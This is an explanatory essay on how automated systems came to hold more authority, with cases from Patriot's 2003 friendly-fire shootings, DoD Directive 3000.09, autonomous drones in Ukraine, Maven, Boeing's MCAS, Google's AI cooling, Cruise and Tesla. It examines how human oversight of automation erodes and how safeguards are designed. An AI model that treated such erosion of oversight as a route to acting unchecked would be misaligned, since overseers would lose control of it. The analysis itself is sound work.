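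*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the operators' job changed "by degrees". Each upgrade added automation to handle harder threats, until people who had once controlled the weapon were mainly supervising it. Meanwhile, the Army's evaluators kept assessing Patriot as though people still controlled it by hand.

This only partly resembles permission creep in software. The decision to use automatic mode against Scuds was made openly and for a good reason, but the Army never properly reconsidered whether that mode was suitable for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

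### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. In a 2005 report summary, the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

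The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which Patriot wrongly classified as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. The rules allowed Patriot to fire at such missiles in self-defense, so the crew acted within its authority as it understood the situation.

Commanders then wanted a second look before anything fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could select a target but could not shoot at it. The crew's silence now meant different things depending on two settings:

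| Setting | If the crew does nothing | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Patriot doesn't fire | Authorize the engagement |
| Automatic, launchers ready | Patriot fires | Stop the engagement |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Patriot doesn't fire | Bring a launcher to ready, after which Patriot fires at any target it has selected |

The second shooting happened under the new arrangement. The Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile, apparently because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

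In software-agent terms, standby had removed Patriot's access to firing. The director meant to restore that access but still decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, however, the system needed no further step to launch once a launcher was ready, so the order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

Accounts of the second shooting differ on how the F/A-18 came to be hit. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 study describe the jet as misclassified. In Hawley's later account, the missile track was false, and the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the jet instead. If that is right, the operators could not have examined the track more closely and learned that they were about to hit an aircraft. They would have needed to realize that the track was false. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain it had engaged an F/A-18.

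An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the operators were left to decide

Automation had left the Patriot crews with the hardest part of the job, recognizing the rare cases that the computer got wrong. An Army general asked Hawley's organization how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Habituation may have played a part, but Patriot's culture also gave crews an official reason not to question the computer, because it emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system. Training consisted largely of drills, and it never covered the finding from earlier tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified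 objects.

The Defense Science Board identified two other problems that no operator could have fixed from the console. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which sends a coded query and listens for the right reply, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defense systems also shared much less information than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Better supervision would have helped, but supervisors would still have lacked information they needed to check classifications.

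The scale of the failure depends on what one divides by. Hawley's 2007 study counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board counts about 41,000 coalition flights:

2 / 11 ≈ 18% of engagements

2 / 41,000 ≈ one in 20,500 flights

Both figures are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare mistake about friendly aircraft could account for a large share of the times Patriot fired. The first figure matters more to an operator deciding whether to trust a particular decision to fire, and the second matters more to a pilot. For the same reason, when dangerous commands are rare, many of the commands an automated reviewer blocks will be blocked by mistake.

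### What changed after the shootings

The quickest remedy was to withdraw the authority to fire. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of action, because there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. As of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

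Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covered an Army briefing that recommended operating Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. It also tested a coordination center so that engagements would no longer depend on two people in a van.

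These changes did not solve the problem quickly. When the Army tested new Patriot software a few years later, Hawley found that attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. In 2017 Hawley reported that training had not become much longer and that crews still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient.

For about 20 years, Patriot operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and users could claim to meet it as long as somebody sat at the console. Human authority over the weapon therefore stayed roughly the same on paper while people became less able to exercise it. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

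Leaving the decision to a human doesn't prevent such mistakes either. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board, after mistaking it for an attacking fighter. The ship had Aegis, a highly automated combat system, but the captain made the decision to fire, so a requirement for human approval would not have changed the outcome. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. Unlike the Patriot crews, who believed incorrect computer output, the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data under the stress of a surface battle.

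### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued its policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and, according to Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on.

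The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", though people often describe it that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in the department's policy and that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A commander may exercise judgment by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, while letting the machine select individual targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision left the meaning of "appropriate levels" as unclear as before. An official quoted by the Department of Defense called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

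The directive is more definite about testing and approval. The armed services must test weapons under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, a distinction that the tactical director in the F/A-18 shooting apparently lost track of.

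For some autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also give approval before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Whether a weapon needs this review depends largely on how the department intends to use it:

| System and intended use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Not required |
| Supervised autonomous defense of a base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, engaging only equipment | Not required |
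| Supervised autonomous defense of a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel, engaging only equipment | Not required |
| Autonomous use of non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment | Not required |
| An autonomous drone built to attack people or vehicles | Required twice |
| An approved autonomous weapon with substantially different software, targets or setting | Required twice again |
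| Cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons | Outside the directive |

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive guards against the kind of drift that occurred with Patriot. Commanders must get the senior approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption from review. A changed environment can also require new testing. Few companies have a comparable rule for a software agent that moves from reading logs to changing production servers.

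The exemption for defensive weapons is harder to assess. It exists because an operator may not have time to approve each shot, but the same lack of time makes supervision difficult. The exemption covers weapons used against "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people, so it depends on the weapon's ability to recognize its intended targets. A Patriot battery that fires automatically at ballistic missiles would appear to qualify, but in 2003 Patriot killed three people when it fired at what it had wrongly classified as missiles.

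The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on September 3 with no reported new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force, although the department could have revised it without publicity. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has separately approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

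The memorandum calls for deliberate adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, and it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It doesn't say that the new version should loosen the senior review, and either aim could shape the revision. If the department relaxes the rules, it will widen authority openly, on a timetable announced in advance.

### Drones that lose their radio link

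The war in Ukraine has put pressure on human control because most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, who flies them, identifies the target and decides when to strike. Jamming, terrain or distance can break the link, and the drone then usually falls or drifts off course. A drone that can finish the attack by itself can continue without the link.

Reports of such attacks go back at least to June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, struck Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks. According to the SBU, some of the drones lost their signal, switched to AI to follow a planned route, and detonated automatically on reaching targets that people had chosen beforehand. This is the attacker's own account of a successful operation, so it isn't independent evidence of how well the method worked.

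By mid-2026 more limited forms of autonomy were common. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as routine in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. It also reports that Russia has been developing the V2U, which it calls a fully autonomous drone. But the analysis is inconsistent about how far this has gone, saying in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The cautious reading is that some Russian drones can operate without an operator, but it is unclear how reliably they find and choose targets.

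Whether a weapon chooses its target or only finishes the attack matters for authority. Suppose an operator marks a truck on a video feed and the drone flies the last few hundred meters by itself. A person selected the target, so the weapon would normally count as semi-autonomous under the US directive. But if the link is lost and the truck turns out to be an ambulance, nobody can call off the attack. A person still made the decision, but earlier and with older information. If the drone instead searches an area and picks its own truck, the person has decided only where to send it.

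Jamming also exposes a weakness in one of the directive's safeguards. A US weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander intended must stop or request operator input. Without a radio link it can't get that input, so it has to stop, and an enemy could defeat it by jamming alone. A commander can reduce this problem by approving a wider area or a longer period before launch, but that leaves more decisions to the weapon.

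The labor that drones require adds to the pressure to automate. CSIS reports that a single strike by a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people. Defenders also face large attacks. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, roughly 170 a day, as well as 222 missiles. Hawley is pessimistic about supervision but accepts that some massed missile attacks require a high level of automation. In those attacks, an operator who distrusts the computer too much can be as dangerous as one who trusts it blindly.

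In this war, armies have openly given the machines more authority to keep their weapons working. CSIS urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now. It argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that American forces will fall behind if they remain cautious indefinitely. This argument from competition supports gathering evidence under controlled conditions more strongly than it supports sending autonomous weapons into combat.

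The US government is already committing more money and staff. CSIS says that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that the request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027. The command would have a mission to build and use uncrewed systems at scale, and it would probably notice the drawbacks of restrictions sooner than their benefits. Its creation would not by itself let any weapon fire without approval.

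### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The armed forces set the limits on how most weapons are used. Companies that supply AI models also set conditions on their use. A disagreement over those conditions became public in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

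Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle and accepted that they might become important for national defense. The Defense Department wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, arguing that the government, not a supplier, should decide, within the law, how to use the tools it buys.

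In the memorandum NSPM-11, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable it, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum keeps responsibility with commanders and agency heads, and it prohibits unauthorized or unlawful surveillance.

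The government has a strong argument against letting a supplier switch off a system during an operation, because lives may depend on the system and voters can't remove a company's chief executive. The argument is weaker against a restriction that both sides agreed to before the military began using the system, since commanders can plan around a known limit. CSIS goes further than the memorandum and wants the government to own the software that coordinates uncrewed forces, partly to protect it from company executives' decisions.

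Anthropic's argument is strongest on reliability, because a developer may know about weaknesses that a customer hasn't discovered. Its position also offers some protection against changes in policy, since a contract that rules out autonomous weapons would still do so if the department relaxed Directive 3000.09. But the government objects to this because it doesn't want a private contract to preserve a restriction that elected officials have decided to drop.

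The memorandum is an open attempt to take suppliers out of the decision. It doesn't itself permit a machine to attack without human approval, and the directive's requirements still apply to autonomous weapons no matter who supplies the model. The Next Web described the dispute as ongoing when the memorandum appeared in June.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

Software can influence a decision to kill without controlling a weapon. The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps people select targets. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made it a program of record, which gives it a formal and lasting place in the department's plans. The department's Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, and people usually apply it to the drone or missile that carries out the attack. CSIS argues that the directive should explicitly cover software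 that selects targets and directs force.

Maven, which Palantir supplies, played a large part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November, reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war.

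One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These causes are alleged, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Palantir's statement and the reports of outdated intelligence could both be true, because software that works as designed can still present a school as a military site if its records are old.

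Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that Anthropic's leadership did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in Minab. If a human did make the final decision there, people held the formal authority to attack throughout. The central question is whether their judgment had weakened. Answering it would take records the public doesn't have, showing what Maven displayed, how old the information was, who saw the warnings, and how much time the approving officer had.

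### Human control in the US-China talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

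Even a written promise of human involvement would have little effect unless it specified what the human must know and be able to do. People were involved in both Patriot shootings, and a person gave the order that led to the second. A more useful agreement would state which weapons may fire unless somebody stops them, and how much time that person must have to decide.

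## Authority and automation in aircraft, cars and industrial plants

Manufacturers, regulators and plant owners also have to decide how much a machine may do by itself. In a well-documented case, Boeing's engineers gave an automated system more control over the 737 MAX airliner, and nobody repeated the full safety analysis.

### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose tend to rise in certain maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules and a table of values and did not learn. The case is therefore evidence about how organizations expand a machine's powers, not about how AI behaves.

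Aircraft engineers use "authority" to mean how far a system can move a control surface, which is access in the terms used so far. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gave authority in the sense of permission when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017.

MCAS activated based on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing extended MCAS to deal with poor handling that its test pilots had found near a stall at low speed.

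| | First design | Certified design |
|---|---|---|
| When it could activate | At high speed, in unusual maneuvers | At high or low speed |
| Maximum stabilizer movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use at a time | One | One |
| Covered by the system safety assessment | Yes | Only the high-speed part |

At low speed, the software no longer needed a high G-force reading before it acted, so one faulty angle sensor was enough to trigger it. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to their total, so MCAS could reset and push the nose down again. The shop's cap on single refunds had the same gap.

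An earlier MCAS, on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, had tighter limits than the 737 MAX version. It compared at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. Yet the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because it was already flying on the tanker.

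The larger limit made the pilot's reaction time much more important. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognize an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so it could travel

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds

0.27 × 10 = 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds,

and in the second case it would reach the 2.5-degree limit first. Under the original limit it would have stopped at 0.6 degrees, however slow the pilot was. Boeing had reason to worry about slow pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", a term that normally implies the loss of the aircraft. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA.

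### The reviews that followed the change

Two senior managers of the MAX program approved the redesign on March 30, 2016, so Boeing expanded MCAS deliberately, unlike the online shop that gave its agent access to production servers by accident. The case is still an example of permission creep because nobody assessed the enlarged system as a whole afterward.

Boeing had analyzed failures of the MCAS software using Revision C of its requirements, which covered only high speeds. It added low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no new analysis. It had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because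 the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position each time.

Boeing's engineers raised the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 one of them asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments, and another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning the stabilizer would be badly out of position. Participants in a meeting on June 22 agreed on a small fix for the pilot's complaint, decided that faulty sensors required no redesign, and called for no additional flight tests.

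The FAA might have caught the problem, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who act on its behalf under a long-standing arrangement. By November 2016, these employees were responsible for 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated that too in the last months before certification. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification organization, and 45 worked in the FAA office that oversaw it.

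Accounts differ on what the FAA knew. Boeing says it told the agency about the expansion many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in test flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that flight-test staff did know, but that key certification engineers and the people who approve pilot training said they did not, according to AIN (2020). Both accounts can be true, because the information reached the FAA in pieces and went to groups that didn't talk to each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) adds that MCAS did not get a detailed review early on because Boeing indicated that it would seldom activate. In a later report, covered in AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the inspector general blamed the FAA's guidance and processes for a "significant misunderstanding"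 of the software.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could mean a "greater certification and training impact". On the morning the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

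### The two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack reading. MCAS responded as though the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

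The greater stabilizer movement was one cause among several. The same bad sensor also set off other, confusing warnings, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would cope with all of them at once. A crew on the same Lion Air jet had survived an MCAS failure on its previous flight, but Boeing's safety case relied on every crew responding correctly. The Ethiopian crash happened even though regulators and Boeing had told airlines which emergency procedure to use, and Boeing had described MCAS to them.

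Boeing has since changed MCAS to rely on two sensors, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the new version doesn't activate repeatedly. Both changes restore limits that the tanker already had.

The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violation of the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded more broadly that complying with every regulation doesn't guarantee that a complex aircraft is safe. As in Rasmussen's account of drift, each group had checked its own part, but no one was responsible for how the parts worked together.

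### Google's data-center cooling

Google moved more cautiously when it let AI control the cooling of its data centers. It began with software from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that only made recommendations, which people had to check and carry out. Evans and Gao (2016) announced the first results in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*.

In 2018 Google let the software control the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the idea came from the operators. They had learned useful things from the software's recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The direct-control system produces new instructions every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which would be tedious to approve by hand.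 The operators' complaint resembles that of programmers who tire of approval prompts. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the software moved from about level 4, where it selects an action for a person to carry out, to about level 7, where it acts while people monitor it.

When Google gave its software the power to act, it also added limits. The software discards any action it rates as low-confidence and checks the rest against safety rules that the operators wrote. The data center's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own rules before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes smoothly to the conventional rules the site used before, and an operator can switch to them at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of operating conditions than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings. Boeing, by contrast, widened the range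 of MCAS without changing its checks.

Gamble and Gao reported savings of 12% at launch, rising to about 30% over nine months. These figures are relative to the sites' performance before AI control, so changes in weather, workload or equipment could account for some of the improvement. The higher figure of 40% from 2016 doesn't show that direct control saves less, because the two announcements used different measures and periods. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such reported savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another data center would save.

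Google planned to expand the AI's operating range as the technology matured. By July 2022 the software was still adjusting Google's data centers, and the company had begun selling a similar service to its cloud customers, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners of the corporate* (2022). Google hasn't publicly disclosed how far the range has grown since then.

### Writing limits for a cooling plant

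*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial that shows much more clearly how such limits work. The trial, run with Trane, a company that makes building-control systems, used reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trying actions and measuring the results. The AI controlled the chillers, which cool water for air conditioning, at a university and at a complex containing shops, flats and a clinic.

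The AI had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on what the sensors should show afterwards. Software can guarantee a limit on an action, such as the lowest temperature setting, by never issuing a forbidden command. It can only predict whether an action will make the water too warm in an hour. The AI therefore made each prediction with several neural networks and kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks disagree, α sets the degree of caution, and u is the limit. When the networks disagree, the AI has to stay further from the limit.

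The hardest part was finding out what the limits were. Building managers could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never needed to write down every rule in advance. Sometimes their rules conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Some limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too, and Trane and the researchers had to revise them. An owner who writes a refund policy for an AI agent faces the same difficulty.

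Each trial lasted three months. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These trials are better evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, although Google, DeepMind and Trane staff ran them. The savings were smaller on hot days and under heavy demand, when the equipment was near its maximum and the AI had fewer choices.

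*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as only two field experiments because it didn't lead to a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also doesn't count Google's data centers as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there. This doubt concerns the method and doesn't affect whether Google gave the software direct control.

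### A chemical plant in Japan

In January and February 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. The AI adjusted valves to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within its quality standard while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had been doing this by hand because conventional automatic control had never worked for this task.

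The companies say they developed the AI on a simulator of the plant, checked its behavior before connecting it to the real valves, and kept the plant's existing safety functions in place. The 35-day trial covered only winter, and ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR, waited for about a year of use before formally adopting the system in 2023. It reported that the plant used about 40% less steam than under manual control, though, as with Google, the figure comes from companies with an interest in the result.

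### Raising the speed limit for automated lane keeping

Plant owners decide mainly about their own sites, but cars share the road with people who had no say in the decision, so governments usually set the limits for automated driving. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver looks away. The driver must be ready to take over when the car signals, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car stops itself.

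The first version of the regulation, adopted in 2020, allowed these systems to operate at up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway means in traffic jams. An amendment adopted in June 2022 raised the maximum to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. It took effect in January 2023. The new maximum is a little over twice the old one, but the job becomes harder by more than that. If a car brakes at 5 meters per second squared, its stopping distance is

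16.7² / (2 × 5) ≈ 28 meters at 60 km/h

36.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 130 meters at 130 km/h,

so its sensors have to recognize an obstacle almost five times as far away. A driver who takes 10 seconds to respond to a request also leaves the car to cover 361 meters by itself, compared with 167.

Regulators can't have based the increase on much experience, because the first car approved under the regulation, from Mercedes-Benz, had gone on sale in Germany only the month before. But the amendment just raised the maximum speed that a carmaker could apply for. A national authority still had to approve each system for a specific speed, so no existing car was automatically allowed to go faster. Germany approved the Mercedes system for 60 km/h in December 2021 and for 95 km/h in December 2024, still well below the new maximum. Because each system needed its own approval, setting the general limit too high would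 not immediately put unsafe cars on the road.

### Cruise in San Francisco

California authorized Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In June 2022, the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. On August 10, 2023, it voted three to one to allow paid service throughout the city at all hours.

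The city had objected, and its fire department had recorded dozens of cases that year in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. One commissioner who voted in favor acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

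On October 2, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, and Cruise's permits allowed it. The software was wrong about its situation, as MCAS was when it received a false angle.

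The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not seen footage of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had played them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise's staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what happened after the first impact. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month.

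California could withdraw Cruise's authority in a day, much faster than regulators grounded the MAX. But both regulators depended on the companies for the facts. The power to revoke a permit immediately offers little protection if the agency relies on the company to disclose failures fully.

### Tesla's attention checks

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer through city streets and obey traffic signals, but the driver remains responsible and has to watch the road. The car checks that the driver is watching. These checks protect the human supervision that justifies letting the software drive, without limiting what the software can do. Relaxing them shifts work from the driver to the software, even if the driver's legal responsibility stays the same.

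For years Tesla's cars checked that drivers were paying attention mainly by detecting a hand on the steering wheel, and some drivers defeated the check by hanging a weight there. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million US cars to strengthen the warnings in Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found the controls inadequate. In April 2024 the agency said it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

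Later in 2024 Tesla dropped the requirement to keep touching the wheel in Full Self-Driving, as long as the cabin camera showed that the driver was watching the road. There is a good case for this change, because a hand on the wheel is a poor sign of attention and drivers learn to ignore constant reminders. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version would let drivers text, "depending on context of surrounding traffic". The same case can't be made for texting, because a driver reading a phone isn't supervising the car. Texting at the wheel is also illegal in most US states.

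US regulators don't have to approve such a change in advance. Tesla can send it to cars overnight, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and press for a recall. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used advertising law instead. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers, and threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars in the state. It dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing. The new marketing may give drivers a more accurate idea of the system, but it doesn't settle how long they may look away.

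### Who decided, and on what evidence

| Case | Who widened the machine's role | Main evidence at the time | Reassessment of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Boeing's managers; the FAA then certified the aircraft | Test flights, and a safety analysis of the earlier design | None |
| Google's cooling | Google, at its operators' request | About two years of recommendations | New safeguards and a narrower range; no published outside review |
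| Japanese chemical plant | The plant's owner | Simulation, a 35-day trial, then about a year of use | Checks at each stage, by the companies' account |
| UN Regulation 157 | Governments, then a national authority for each system | Technical requirements and tests, with little road experience | Required before a carmaker can use a higher speed |
| Cruise | Two California agencies | Limited service and the company's reports | Split between the agencies |
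| Tesla's attention checks | Tesla | Its own data, mostly unpublished | No outside approval before release |

A larger increase in authority didn't always lead to a worse outcome. Google's software went from giving advice to running the equipment, a bigger step than letting MCAS move the stabilizer further. But Google's operators knew what the software would control and could return to the old rules within minutes. MAX pilots had less time to respond, and most had never heard of MCAS.

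It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. A badly cooled data center costs Google money, so the people who set the limits had a strong reason to get them right. Boeing, Cruise and Tesla gained from wider use of their systems, while passengers, pedestrians and other drivers bore much of the risk. Outside review is supposed to correct for that, but it worked poorly when the reviewer relied on the company's description of what had changed.

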